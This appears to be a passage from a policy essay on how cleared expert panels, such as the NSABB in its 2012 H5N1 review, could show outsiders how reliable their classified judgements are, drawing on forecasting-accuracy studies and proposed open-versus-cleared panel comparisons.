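People without a clearance still can't judge the briefing. Michael Osterholm, who voted with the minority, called it one of the most "incomplete" and "useless" he had ever heard, in a leaked letter that CIDRAP News covered in *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012). He also accused officials of choosing speakers who would lead the board to its decision. He said the briefing influenced many members, according to Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board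 that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications*. Amy Patterson, an official at the National Institutes of Health, denied any bias. She could not discuss the briefing's contents but said many members had found it "thorough and helpful", according to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012). The leaked letter also mentioned an unpublished finding from the meeting, so a closed session doesn't guarantee secrecy.

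A cleared group can show outsiders how accurate it is on other questions. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, found that a classified prediction market for intelligence analysts was more accurate than 99 forecasts from 41 analysis reports. But the reports expressed their forecasts in words, which other analysts had to convert into percentages. Those analysts' own forecasts were about as accurate as the market's, which weakens the case that the market itself produced the advantage. Outsiders could learn this without reading any classified reports. A cleared uplift panel could publish its scores on test questions in the same way, if it could find suitable ones.

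A government could put the same question to an open panel and a cleared one, then publish everything from the first and only the result from the second. If the results are similar, either the secrets don't change the answer much or both panels made the same error. If the results differ widely, the cause may be the secrets or the choice of members. The cleared panel could help distinguish these causes by answering both before and after seeing the classified material, although members who have worked with such material before can't forget what they already know.

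The intelligence forecasting tournament unintentionally compared forecasters who had access to secrets with forecasters who didn't. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* reports that the public forecasters' prediction market did about as well as the intelligence analysts', so access to secrets gave the analysts no obvious advantage on those questions. The paper attributes part of the 30% lead often claimed for superforecasters over analysts to a better formula for combining the forecasts. Access to secrets would probably matter more for questions about a weapons programme, because journalists report on elections and wars but rarely on delays inside a secret plant.

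Publishing both panels' estimates can hint at what the secret evidence shows. If the open panel estimates a saving of 5 months and the cleared panel 20, foreign governments will suspect that the secret evidence points to a much larger saving. The government could instead announce only whether each estimate is above its six-month threshold. That would reveal less, but outsiders could not tell whether the cleared panel had estimated 7 months or 20.
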